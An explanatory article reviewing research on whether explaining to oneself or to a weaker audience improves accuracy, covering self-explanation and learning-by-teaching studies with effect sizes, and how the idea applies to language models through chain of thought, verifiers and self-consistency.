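# Does explaining to a weaker audience make a reasoner more accurate?

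## What does it mean for explaining to make a reasoner more accurate?

Learning by teaching is the idea that people come to know a subject better by explaining it to someone who knows it less well. Fiorella, in *Learning by Teaching*, traces the idea to the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote that "while we teach, we learn", and gives peer tutoring and small-group discussion as present-day examples. Psychologists have run experiments on it since at least 1980. They have also studied self-explanation, in which learners explain material to themselves while they study or solve problems. More recently, computer scientists have begun to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give more correct answers when they must explain them to a reader, checker or student that can solve fewer problems than they can. In both fields, the explainer is the person or model that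 produces the explanation, and the weaker audience is the less knowledgeable recipient.

Popular versions of the idea often rely on a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman. In *Richard P. Feynman, Teacher*, Goodstein (1989) recalls asking Feynman, his colleague at the California Institute of Technology, why particles such as electrons obey a set of rules known as Fermi-Dirac statistics. Feynman promised to prepare a freshman lecture on it. A few days later he admitted that he "couldn't reduce it to the freshman level", which he took to mean that physicists did not really understand it.

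Feynman was describing a test of understanding. Failure to produce a simple explanation is evidence of a gap, but that does not mean producing one closes the gap, and in this case the attempt only revealed it. Goodstein also gives a reason to distrust explainers' own sense of how simple they are being. When Feynman lectured to Caltech's first- and second-year students between 1961 and 1963, the undergraduates gradually stopped coming while professors and graduate students took their seats, and Feynman may never have noticed.

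The popular claim is stronger than Feynman's test because it holds that explaining improves the explainer. "Improves" can mean that the explainer becomes more accurate immediately, becomes more accurate later, or gains from selection by the audience. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

### One arithmetic problem

McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *Is self-explanation worth the time?*, used the problem 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8 with children of about seven to ten. The answer is 7, because both sides must have the same total. Many children read the equals sign as an instruction to add up the numbers before it, and write 15.

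Suppose Ana writes 15 and then explains the problem to her younger brother. She tells him that both sides have to match, tries her own answer, finds 15 on the left and 23 on the right, and changes the 15 to a 7. This is a gain in immediate accuracy, which means that the explainer is right more often on the problem she is explaining. An experimenter would measure it by comparing how often children who explain and children who do not explain get the final answer right. If Ana had handed in her answer before she started to explain, the explanation could not have changed it.

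Suppose a teacher marks the 15 wrong, tells Ana that the answer is 7, and asks her to explain why. If explaining helps her fill the blank in __ + 6 = 8 + 5 + 6 with 13 next week, with nobody to explain to, it has improved her later accuracy, meaning her accuracy on subsequent tests or new problems. McEldoon and colleagues looked for this kind of gain. They gave every child the right answer before asking for any explanation, so their experiment didn't measure immediate accuracy. They then tested the children straight afterwards and again about two weeks later, partly on problems with an unfamiliar layout. Explaining could also improve only immediate accuracy, if Ana caught her mistake while talking but made it again the following week.

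An audience can also affect accuracy by choosing among a reasoner's answers. Suppose Ana tries the problem three times, explaining her answer each time, and her brother decides which attempt to keep. Each attempt has a 40 percent chance of being right, independent of the others. If her brother always recognises a right answer, the kept answer is wrong only when all three attempts are wrong. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so the kept answer is right about 78 percent of the time. If he chooses at random, it is right 40 percent of the time. If he prefers explanations that are easy to follow, such as "you just add up the numbers", and so keeps a wrong answer whenever he is offered one, it is right only when all three attempts are right, about 6 percent of the time. Ana knows the same arithmetic in every case, and only her brother's judgement differs. His choices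 can affect her later accuracy only if they change how she answers next time, for instance because she drops the explanations he rejects.

### More accurate than what?

An experiment on explaining compares the explainers' scores with those of another group, and the choice of that group can determine the result. The comparison most favorable to explaining is with a group that solves the same problems and does nothing more. Any advantage over that group might come from explaining, but it might also come from the extra time, a second look at the material or having to recall it. A comparison group that rereads also gets the second look, one that takes notes also puts things into words, and one that practices recall also retrieves the material from memory. People who explain the material to themselves do nearly everything the explainers do except address a listener, so comparing the two groups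 is the most direct test of whether an audience adds anything.

Fiorella describes a 2018 experiment by Koh and colleagues in which the choice of comparison group mattered. Students learned about the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch as its source moves past. Some then taught it on video from memory, some taught it with notes in front of them, and others recalled it without teaching. On a later test, the students who taught from memory and those who only recalled both scored higher than those who taught with notes. Teaching from memory therefore looks valuable compared with teaching with notes, but much less so compared with plain recall. Jarrett pointed out in an article for the British Psychological Society that every group, including the recall group, had studied expecting to teach. This expectation, known as teaching expectancy, may itself help learning, so the recall group's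 scores may not reflect recall alone.

Time is the hardest thing to hold equal. To control for it, McEldoon and colleagues used two comparison groups. One solved the same six problems as the explainers, and the other solved twelve, to fill the time that explaining takes. The scores below come from an eight-problem test, on which children earned a point for each problem where they used a correct procedure.

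| Group | Problems practised | Average minutes | Score before (of 8) | Score straight after (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problems, no explaining | 6 | 6.3 | 1.53 | 3.12 |
| Explaining | 6 | 14.3 | 2.05 | 4.57 |
| Extra practice | 12 | 12.0 | 2.39 | 4.32 |

The explainers did much better than the children who did the same problems in less than half the time, but only slightly better than those who spent nearly as long on extra practice.

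An experimenter can also hold practice time constant and let the number of problems vary. In *Practice Less, Explain More*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave adults 60 minutes of calculus practice. Those who wrote out explanations got through 16.9 problems on average, against 58.9 for those who did not, and both groups improved by about nine percentage points. Explaining therefore appears to have produced more than three times as much improvement per problem, but it made no difference to the overall score for the same practice time. The explainers also received automated comments on what they wrote, and a correct explanation to read after two failed attempts, so Chen and colleagues caution against crediting explanation alone for the result.

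### Effect sizes

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers put results on a common scale before they combine them. The usual scale is the effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Lipsey, Puzio and colleagues (2012), in *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, give the example of a 10-point difference on a reading test with a standard deviation of 40, which is an effect size of 0.25. The version called Hedges' g includes a correction for small samples:

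g = (1 − 3/(4n − 9)) × (explainers' average − comparison average) / pooled standard deviation

Here n is the total number of people in both groups, and the pooled standard deviation combines the spread within each group. With 40 people, the correction shrinks the result by about 2 percent.

For the children's scores straight after practice, the formula gives an effect size of about 0.51 for explaining compared with solving the same six problems without explaining, and about 0.09 compared with solving twelve. Both calculations use the same 21 explainers. These figures use raw averages, so part of the 0.51 reflects the lower starting point of the children who solved six problems without explaining. McEldoon and colleagues adjusted for the pretest and still found no reliable advantage over extra practice on this measure.

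*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Across 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants, asking people to explain material to themselves had an average effect of g = 0.55, meaning that explainers scored on average 0.55 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the average explainer scores at about the 71st percentile of the comparison group.

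This percentile ranks people, so it does not mean that explainers get 71 percent of answers right, or 21 percent more of them. On a 100-question test, an effect size of 0.55 amounts to five or six more right answers if the standard deviation is 10 questions, and 11 more if it is 20. Lipsey and colleagues also warn against the common habit of calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large whatever the subject. They note that few programmes of any kind reach 0.3 on standardised reading and mathematics tests, so 0.5 there would be huge.

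The pooled figures also vary with the choice of comparison. Bisra's average effect is 0.67 where the comparison group got no additional explanation or activity, and 0.30 where it used some other study technique. These averages correspond to the 75th and 62nd percentiles of the comparison group. For 47 of the 69 comparisons, the original studies did not report how the groups' study times compared.

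### When the explainer is a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. To generate text, the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, which developers set by training. They run the model on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjust the weights so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions to arithmetic problems.

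Reinforcement learning trains a model without worked solutions to copy. The model generates attempts at a problem, a procedure scores each one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from a verifier, which is a program or second model that judges solutions. For Ana's problem, a verifier could check whether the answer is 7. A weaker model can also act as the verifier without an answer key, judging from the written solution alone. Researchers call the stronger model, which writes the solutions, the prover.

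Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A model that must fill the blank at once computes the number from the problem alone. If it first writes that the left side comes to 15 and that 15 minus 8 is 7, it computes the answer from those words as well. As with Ana, an explanation can therefore change the model's answer only if it comes before the answer or the model gets a chance to revise.

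Models differ from people in how they learn. Ana may remember next week what she worked out today, but a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use and change only if someone trains it. An instruction such as "explain this to a seven-year-old" changes only the text that the model works from, so it can affect only immediate accuracy. If the explanation stays in the conversation while the user poses another problem, it may help with that problem too, but the help ends once the explanation is no longer there. For a model to gain in later accuracy as Ana might, someone has to train it on its explanations or on the audience's response to them.

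For models, the counterpart of study time is computation. A model that writes a 200-word explanation does far more computation than one that outputs a single number, which may explain any improvement in accuracy, even if the imagined reader has no effect. A fairer comparison lets the model use the same amount of computation on ordinary reasoning, or on self-consistency, which means sampling many answers and taking the most frequent. If a model, like Ana, gives the correct answer, 7, on 40 percent of attempts, and 15 and 23 on 30 percent each, then 7 will almost certainly be the most frequent answer over a few hundred attempts. Self-consistency therefore brings accuracy close to 100 percent without an audience. If all the wrong answers are 15, self-consistency selects 15 instead and accuracy falls towards zero. An audience that picks the right answer in this second case improves accuracy in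 a way that taking the most frequent answer could not.

Comparisons also need to account for access to correct answers. McEldoon and colleagues told the children in every group the right answers, so the children could learn them without explaining. Experiments that train models usually use an answer key too, either to score the prover or to train the verifier, and a model rewarded for matching the key can improve without any reader. A model trained to explain to a weaker audience should therefore be compared with one trained on the same problems and key but without that audience. Training for a weaker audience may make a model more accurate than an untrained one but less accurate than one trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax, the accuracy a model gives up when it is also trained for legibility, meaning reasoning that a given reader can easily follow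 and judge.

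## Does explaining to oneself make people more accurate?

Textbooks often list the steps of a solution and leave out the reasons for them. In one physics textbook, a block hangs from three strings that meet in a knot. The worked solution begins by treating the knot, not the block, as the body whose forces must balance, and gives no reason for the choice. The reader has to work out that all three strings pull on the knot and that, because the knot stays still, the three pulls must cancel.

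In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues recorded eight people as they studied this example and two others. None had taken physics at university. They first read the textbook's chapters on measurement, vectors, motion and forces, and had to answer questions on each chapter before they could go on. Then they read the examples aloud, explaining to themselves whatever they understood after each line. Finally, they solved 19 problems, 12 modelled on the examples and seven from the end of the chapter on forces.

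The researchers split the group in half by score. The four higher scorers averaged 82 percent and the four lower scorers 46 percent. While studying, the higher scorers had given 15.9 explanations of the physics per example, and the lower scorers 4.3. The higher scorers also noticed that they did not understand something 9.3 times per example, compared with 1.1 times for the lower scorers. Yet before studying the examples, both groups had stated an average of 5.5 of the 12 points into which the researchers divided Newton's laws of motion. While explaining the examples, the higher scorers stated three new points on average and the lower scorers almost none.

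Nobody told these students how much to explain, so their results don't show that explaining made the difference. A more able or more determined student may explain more and solve more problems even if the explaining contributes nothing. A student who already follows an example also has more to say about it, so the understanding may have come first. The higher scorers spent longer on each example too, 13 minutes against about seven. With four people in each half, one unusual student could move the averages a long way.

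### Telling students to explain

To find out whether explaining causes learning, an experimenter has to decide who explains. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, did this with 24 eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old. They read a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system from a biology textbook. After each sentence, fourteen of them had to say what it meant to them. At 22 points the experimenter also asked them what a part of the system, such as the septum, was for. The other ten read the passage twice and were not asked to explain it. Every student took a test before reading and a longer one at least a week afterwards, with the passage available to consult.

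The explainers improved by 32 percentage points and the rereaders by 22. On the hardest questions, which required inferences the passage did not spell out, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The researchers also used each student's answers and drawings to work out how the student thought blood travels. Half of the 24 students began with a single loop, in which blood leaves the heart, reaches the body and comes back. Blood actually travels in two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, and both start and end at the heart. Eight of the 14 explainers finished with the most accurate version of the two-loop picture, as did two of the nine rereaders who did not start with it.

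In this experiment the researchers decided which students would explain, so a natural inclination to explain cannot account for the difference. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim, which the physics study does not. Ability does not seem to account for the difference either. The explainers scored slightly higher on a standard achievement test, but they kept their advantage when the researchers adjusted for those scores, and the five explainers with the highest test scores gained no more than the five with the lowest.

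The causal claim still has weak points. Chi and colleagues do not report randomly assigning students to the groups. The explainers spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on the passage, and the rereaders 1 hour and 6 minutes. Bisra adds that students who needed more time could return for another session, and people tend to remember more when they spread out their study. Only the explainers were asked what each part was for, and some of the hardest test questions depended on knowing this.

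Chi and colleagues also compared explainers with each other. All four students who averaged 87 explanations reached the most accurate picture of the circulation, but only one of the four who averaged 29 did. This suggests that more explaining brings more learning, but each student again chose how much to explain, so the comparison has the same weakness as the physics study.

### How explaining might correct a mistake

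One proposed mechanism is that explaining makes readers supply what a text leaves out. The passage on the circulatory system stated the purpose of only 11 of the 22 parts it described, and the septum was not among the 11. One sentence stated that the septum divides the heart lengthwise into two sides, and the next that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. A student who had to explain these sentences said that the septum was "like a wall" that stops the blood from getting mixed up. She had inferred its purpose by combining the two sentences with ordinary knowledge of what dividers do.

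The inference was then useful for a test question that asked why a hole in the septum would make the supply of oxygen less efficient. A hole would let blood carrying oxygen from the lungs mix with blood that has already given up its oxygen. A student who had memorised the two sentences but never asked what the septum was for would have had to work this out from scratch. About 41 percent of the explanations in the experiment linked a sentence to an earlier one, and 30 percent linked it to everyday or background knowledge.

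Readers need relevant knowledge to fill gaps in a text. Bisra cites research in which readers who knew a subject well learned just as much from texts with missing links as from complete ones, while readers who knew little learned more when the text supplied the background.

According to the coverage hypothesis, explaining helps only by supplying missing information, so a text that includes the information should work as well. Across six comparisons that Bisra pooled, people who explained for themselves did better than people who were given an explanation (g = 0.35), which counts against the hypothesis. The evidence from mathematics favors it. Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, report that in the few studies on this question, students learned about as much from reading explanations as from producing them. They also describe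 experiments in which children gained nothing from explaining equations once an instructor had taught them what the equals sign means, apparently because the instruction had given them what they would otherwise have had to infer.

Explaining may also help people notice when something they have just read conflicts with what they believe. Before reading the passage, one boy in the circulatory experiment said that blood goes from the heart to the lungs and from there straight to the rest of the body. He then read that blood returns from the lungs to the left atrium, a chamber of the heart. When he explained this sentence, he said that the blood "has to go back to the heart" before going anywhere else. According to Chi and colleagues, having to say what the sentence meant made him notice that it conflicted with his idea of the route. He corrected that one step and left the rest unchanged.

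They contrast him with a student in another researcher's study who had read about blood clots. When the researcher asked how a cut heals, the student gave the textbook account, in which platelets in the blood form a scab. When the researcher asked for the student's own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. He had learned the right explanation without giving up the wrong one. Chi and colleagues conclude that repair works best sentence by sentence, because a person can hold two complete theories without comparing them.

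Repair also depends on noticing the conflict, which people often fail to do. In the physics study, three of the four higher scorers said they did not understand why the solution treated the knot as the body. None of the lower scorers said this, although they had more to gain from asking. A wrong belief is especially hard to notice when it is coherent. According to Bisra, a later analysis of the circulatory data found that over half of the students had coherent but flawed mental models of the system, and such models let people produce explanations that make perfect sense to them.

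About a quarter of the explanations in the physics and circulatory studies were wrong. This did not seem to hurt the students, since the results looked the same when the researchers left the wrong explanations out of the count. Chi and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation can be useful because it puts a vague idea into words that a later sentence in the text may contradict. This benefit depends on the text being reliable. They also leave open whether explaining can repair misconceptions about force, heat or natural selection. People with these misconceptions start by putting the concept in the wrong category, and they tend to interpret new facts to fit the mistake.

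### The average benefit

Many experimenters have since run similar comparisons. Bisra and four co-authors first published their meta-analysis of them in 2018, and found an average effect of 0.55 across 69 comparisons from 64 research reports, including dissertations. They estimate that 274 comparisons showing no effect would have to be missing from the literature to bring the average below 0.1.

The results vary much more than chance alone would produce, so the researchers sorted the comparisons by what people explained, what they were studying and how long they took.

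| What differed between studies | Average effect (g) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| **What people explained** | | |
| The meaning of a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Reasons for a choice or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Reasons for someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
| Their own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |
| **What they were doing** | | |
| Studying a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Solving problems | 0.48 | 20 |
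| Studying worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| **Study time** | | |
| Longer for the explainers | 0.72 | 16 |
| Equal for both groups | 0.41 | 5 |

Explaining concepts reliably helped more than explaining one's own planning or performance. The differences between tasks and between study times could be due to chance. The figure for equal study time is still the most useful for someone deciding how to spend an hour, but it comes from only five comparisons.

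In the table's third kind of explanation, which Bisra calls "justify for another", people gave reasons for a choice or decision that someone else had made, and were not explaining to a listener. The meta-analysis left out studies in which people explained to another person, so its average does not show whether an audience helps.

Comparing groups of studies in this way can mislead, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. Six comparisons from East Asia have an average effect of 1.19, more than twice the North American average of 0.53. The gap might reflect how students in the two regions learn. It might also reflect how the studies were designed, because nearly all the East Asian studies had people read a text and gave the comparison group nothing extra to do, and effects tend to be larger under those conditions elsewhere too. Bisra considers both explanations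 possible.

An online experiment with random assignment gives firmer evidence about how to ask for an explanation. Bisra assigned 126 people to read a passage with general requests to explain, requests that named particular content, or no requests. The group given general requests did best on short-answer questions about the passage. This fits the idea that explaining works by filling gaps in each reader's own understanding, since a general request lets readers choose which gaps to fill. However, the three groups did not reliably differ on a free-recall test.

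### Do the gains last?

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues' meta-analysis of 26 published experiments on mathematics separated same-day tests from tests given between one week and one month later. Same-day tests already measure later accuracy, but they don't measure how long an improvement lasts. A student who does better an hour after explaining may have forgotten the material by the exam.

| What the test measured | Effect on the same day | Effect after a delay |
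|---|---|---|
| Using procedures on familiar kinds of problem | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Adapting procedures to unfamiliar problems | 0.46 | 0.32 |

All three same-day effects are distinguishable from zero. After a delay, only the effect on unfamiliar problems is, and only barely. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.02 to 0.63. In one of Rittle-Johnson's own experiments, children who had explained answers to equation problems still did better two weeks later, including on problems with unfamiliar features. So the gains don't always vanish, but only nine of the 26 experiments included a delayed test, and the interval for familiar problems, −0.13 to 0.39, includes both no effect and a useful one.

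There is even less evidence from real courses, where only seven of the experiments took place. Students who explained did better by 0.38 on same-day tests of procedures, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 0.15 on tests of concepts, which is well within what chance would produce. Four of the seven experiments used computer programs that gave students individual exercises, and the other three took place in university courses. There is therefore almost no evidence on whether it helps a 12-year-old to explain fractions to herself in an ordinary lesson with pencil and paper. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suspect that people make less effort to explain properly when no experimenter is watching.

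Help with explaining seems to matter, at least for understanding concepts. The effect on same-day tests of concepts was larger in studies that first trained students to explain, or that let them complete a partly written explanation or pick one from a list. In a study of university students reading mathematical proofs, for instance, those who had practised explaining each line in terms of earlier ones understood the proofs better. Students who don't know what a good explanation looks like may not give a useful one when asked only "why?" When Rittle-Johnson asked children why their answers to equations were right, they often just described the steps they had taken.

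In these mathematics experiments, the benefit was not reliably smaller when both groups had the same time to study. Extra time is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although for some studies the researchers had to infer from the descriptions whether the times were equal. Even with equal time, the comparison group may use it less well. Children who spent the time on extra practice problems, as in the experiment with 3 + 4 + 8 = __ + 8, did almost as well as those who explained.

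More recently, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that studying worked examples improves results by a medium amount, but by less in studies that also asked students to explain. Those studies may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that asking for explanations reduced the benefit. The finding fits Bisra's figures, in which explaining helped less with worked examples than with texts or problems, though that difference on its own could be chance. A clear example may already give students most of what they would get from explaining it, while explaining takes time and can distract them from other things they need to learn.

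### Explaining an answer that may be wrong

Both meta-analyses pool results from tests that people took after they had finished explaining, so they don't show whether people who explain a problem are more likely to get that same problem right.

Talking in itself seems to make little difference. Chi and Bassok (1988), in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, cite studies from the 1970s in which people who thought aloud as instructed performed no differently from people who were not given the instruction. There may be exceptions, since Bisra cites evidence that thinking aloud can help with some kinds of problem. People who think aloud report whatever is passing through their minds, whereas explaining requires them to add something, such as a reason for a step. If explaining improves an answer, it probably does so by changing the reasoning.

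Whether explaining to oneself improves reasoning may depend on what the person is explaining. The eighth-graders were explaining a correct textbook, so they could notice when their explanations conflicted with it. Someone explaining her own answer has no correct text to check against, and can find a mistake only if it conflicts with something else she knows. Ana realized her 15 was wrong because she knew that both sides of the equation had to match.

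Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Robert Siegler in which five-year-olds tried to solve a series of number problems. After each attempt, some children explained the correct solution, some explained their own solution before learning whether it was right, and some explained nothing. Those who explained correct solutions went on to solve substantially more problems than those who explained their own, who did no better than those who explained nothing. The children's own solutions were often wrong, so many of them had been justifying mistakes. Two later studies also found that learners improved more at solving problems when they explained correct material than when they explained their own reasoning before learning whether it was right.

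## Do people learn more by teaching than by studying?

Students in experiments on learning by teaching usually explain a correct text, as the eighth-graders did with the passage on the circulatory system, but for someone else's benefit. Fiorella, following a 1980 paper by the psychologists Bargh and Schul, divides this activity into three parts. The student prepares by studying material she expects to teach. She explains it to a person or a camera, and may then interact with whoever is learning from her, for instance by answering questions. Each part could improve her own knowledge, and researchers can stop after any part and test her.

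In *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (2019), Keiichi Kobayashi pooled 28 studies that compared preparing to teach, with or without then teaching, to studying without expecting to teach. Students who only prepared did better than the comparison group by an average of g = 0.35, and those who also taught did better by 0.56. That puts the average student at about the 64th percentile of the comparison group after preparing, and the 71st after also teaching. Both activities helped with deep and superficial learning, and the benefits were still there on delayed tests.

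People therefore learn more on average by teaching than by ordinary studying. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from explaining rather than from expecting to teach or practicing recall.

### Expecting to teach

To isolate the effect of expecting to teach, researchers tell some students that they will teach and others that they will take a test. They then test everyone, and no one actually teaches. *Expecting to Teach Affects Learning During Study of Expository Texts* (Guerrero and Wiley, 2021) describes two such experiments by Nestojko and colleagues (2014). In the first, students had ten minutes to read a 1,541-word passage about historical inaccuracies in a film set in the Crimean War. Some believed they would then teach it to another participant, who would be tested on it. After 25 minutes of an unrelated memory task, these students recalled more of the passage than those who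 had expected a test, and gave better answers to questions about its details.

The second experiment used a textbook passage about the brain and a fill-in-the-blank test. Expecting to teach helped with the blanks about main points but made no difference to those about details. Nestojko and colleagues suggested that students who expect to teach read as a teacher would, picking out the important ideas and working out how they fit together. This is a demanding comparison because the students who expected a test got one and still did worse.

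A 1984 experiment by Benware and Deci had a similar result but is harder to interpret. Students took home a 25-page article on the brain during a two-week break. Those who expected to teach it later did better on questions about concepts, but not on questions that only required memory. Since they read the article at home, they may have spent more time on it than the other students. They also reported more interest and enjoyment, and Benware and Deci thought that motivation explained the result.

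Some experiments have found that expecting to teach doesn't help, or helps only some students. Fiorella cites one from 1995 in which students who expected to explain probability problems learned no more than others, probably because they were anxious about explaining. In another, from 2013, the expectation helped students who thought a good explanation connects new material to what they already know, but not those who thought of explaining as summarising. Expecting to teach seems to make people try harder or pursue a different goal, but they still have to know how to use the extra effort.

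### What teaching adds to preparing

*Role of expectations and explanations in learning by teaching* (Fiorella and Mayer, 2014) separated the effect of preparing to teach from the effect of teaching. Students read a short lesson on the Doppler effect, some expecting to teach it and others expecting a test. Some then taught it by recording a short video lecture for an imaginary student who knew nothing about the subject. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy* (Fiorella, 2013), a master's thesis that Mayer supervised, gives effect sizes for four experiments on this lesson, which appear to be the ones Fiorella and Mayer published in 2013 and 2014. The effect sizes are in Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.

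| Experiment | When students took the test | Gain from expecting to teach (d) | Further gain from teaching (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediately | 0.59 | None found |
| 2 | A week later | None found | 0.79 |
| 3 | Immediately | 0.55 | None found |
| 4 | A week later | None found | 0.90 |

On immediate tests, students who had prepared to teach did better than those who had prepared for a test, and giving the lecture made no further difference. A week later, the advantage of preparing to teach was gone, but students who had given the lecture did much better than those who had only prepared. Fiorella suggests that preparing helps students form an initial picture of the material, while explaining makes them work out what it means, and that this understanding lasts longer. However, the students who lectured also spent more time thinking about the Doppler effect than the others did.

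A study by Guerrero and Wiley casts doubt on the finding that the benefit of preparing to teach disappears within a week. They gave 206 students the same lesson and randomly assigned them to expect either to teach it or to take a test on it. Half took the test immediately and half a week later. Those who had expected to teach scored roughly 0.3 standard deviations higher overall, and their advantage did not reliably differ between the immediate and delayed tests. They did better both on questions that the text answered directly and on those that required an inference. A second experiment, with a harder text about fermentation, also found a benefit after a delay.

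The first experiment may have exaggerated the benefit. Guerrero and Wiley excluded eight students who did not remember that they were supposed to teach, but report no similar exclusion among those who expected a test. Inattentive students may therefore have remained only in the group that expected a test.

These experiments show why subtracting Kobayashi's two averages (0.56 minus 0.35, or 0.21) does not give the effect of explaining. In Fiorella's experiments, the lecture added nothing on immediate tests and 0.79 or 0.90 after a week. An average over both kinds of test can fall between these results without matching either.

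Subtraction is also valid only if explaining adds the same amount however a student has prepared. In the 2014 study, giving the lecture helped students who had studied in order to teach, but not students who had studied for a test. Kobayashi (2024) later found a similar pattern across 39 studies. Teaching had an average benefit of 0.48 (95 percent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.63) for students who had studied expecting to teach. When he included students who had not expected to teach, the average fell to 0.27. Preparing to teach may therefore help partly by making the later explanation more useful.

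Preparing also overlaps with explaining. Kobayashi (2023) argues in *Learning by creating teaching materials* that a student preparing to lecture has already begun to build her explanation, since she selects the important points and puts them in order. Subtracting the benefit of preparing would then remove some of the benefit of explaining. The result could also overstate the benefit of explaining, because some of the students behind the 0.56 answered questions from a live listener, and that figure includes any benefit of interacting.

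The same overlap affects a 2022 meta-analysis by Ribosa and Duran, who found an average benefit of only 0.17 from creating teaching materials such as videos. Kobayashi objects that they combined different kinds of comparison. Some comparison groups had studied in order to teach but stopped before making any materials, so they had already done part of the work. A small difference between them and the students who finished a video doesn't show that making teaching materials is a poor way to learn.

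### Is it only practice at recall?

Trying to recall something strengthens memory of it, and students who practise recall usually do better on later tests than students who reread. Psychologists call this the retrieval practice effect, or testing effect. Students in experiments on teaching often put away the text and their notes before they explain, so they practise recall whether or not the researchers intend it. Koh, Lee and Lim proposed in *The learning benefits of teaching* (2018) that this practice accounts for the whole benefit of teaching.

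They designed their Doppler effect experiment, mentioned earlier for its choice of comparison group, to test this idea. *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective* (Jarrett, 2018) describes the procedure. All 124 students studied the lesson for ten minutes, expecting to teach it without notes. They then spent five minutes on one of four activities, and took an unannounced test a week later. The students who taught with notes read a complete script aloud, word for word. *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2022) gives the effect sizes.

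| What students did for five minutes | Recalled the lesson? | Put together their own explanation? | Advantage over arithmetic (d) | Advantage over reading a script (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught on video from memory | Yes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Wrote down all they could remember | Yes | No | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Read a teaching script aloud | No | No | | |
| Did arithmetic | No | No | | |

The students who taught from memory and those who only recalled the lesson differed by just 0.10. Koh and colleagues concluded that teaching helps the teacher through recalling the material rather than producing an explanation. Every activity took five minutes, so extra time cannot explain the results. Delivering a lesson did much less for students who only had to read it out, so the benefit also depends on what counts as teaching.

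The data still don't fully support the conclusion. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only 31 students, so a measured difference of 0.10 is compatible with a true advantage of about 0.6 for recall or about 0.4 for teaching. Kobayashi, crediting Lachner and colleagues, also points out that students who read a script don't have to recall anything or work out an explanation, so their lower scores could come from the lack of either activity. A better comparison would have students compose their own explanation with the original text in front of them. Kobayashi suggests a similar experiment, and in 2022 he knew of no data on whether the effort of recall changes how much people learn from explaining.

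Other comparisons between explaining and recall have given mixed results. Kobayashi lists several experiments with no reliable difference, in which the effect of explaining compared with recall ranged from −0.47 to 0.28. In others, explaining was better, with effects from 0.36 to 1.10. Fiorella takes the positive results as evidence that explaining has a benefit that recall lacks, probably because it prompts students to organise the material and connect it with what they know.

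Kobayashi is more cautious. Even if explaining clearly beat a plain recall test, that would not settle the matter, because psychologists disagree about why recall helps. One theory is that people who search their memory for a fact also recall related facts, and these connections make the first fact easier to find again. If that is right, explaining could beat the test because it is a richer form of recall, and Koh and colleagues could still be correct. If recall works in a way that doesn't involve making connections, the same result would count against them.

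Explaining aloud tends to help and explaining in writing tends not to, which is harder to reconcile with the recall account. Recall practice seems to work equally well in speech and writing, so it should not produce this difference. A few experiments have also compared explaining aloud with rereading the text, which is probably what most students would otherwise do. In two that Kobayashi cites, students who explained to an imaginary student learned more than students who restudied. This favours teaching over more studying, but the recall account predicts it too.

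Which account is right may not matter much to a student with an exam next week. Closing the book and explaining the material aloud is likely to work better than rereading it, but writing down everything she remembers may work just as well and doesn't require an audience.

### Repeating knowledge and reworking it

Two tutors can cover the same material and learn very different amounts from it. Michelene Chi, who also led the self-explanation studies described above, and her fellow psychologist Rod Roscoe distinguish knowledge-telling from knowledge-building. In knowledge-telling, a tutor repeats, rephrases or summarises the material without checking whether she understands it. In knowledge-building, she notices what she doesn't understand and uses what she already knows to draw new conclusions.

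A student teaching the Doppler effect is repeating the lesson if she says only that a siren sounds higher as it approaches and lower as it moves away. If she then wonders why, she might work out that an approaching ambulance emits each sound wave from a little closer than the last, so the waves reach a listener more often. She can then predict that the driver, who moves with the siren, will hear no change in pitch. Even if the lesson didn't cover the driver, she can now answer a question about him, and if her prediction turns out to be wrong, she can discover that she has misunderstood something.

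Fiorella reports that Roscoe and Chi found that students who have to explain material mostly repeat it. Some questions from a tutee can push them to rework their knowledge, but tutees seldom ask such questions. This could help explain why the benefits of teaching vary so much between experiments, since one student told to teach may summarize the material while another reasons about it in new ways.

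Several studies have found that students who add more inferences, examples and analogies to their explanations do better afterwards. This correlation alone is weak evidence that reworking the material causes learning, because the students may have understood it better to begin with, as with the physics students.

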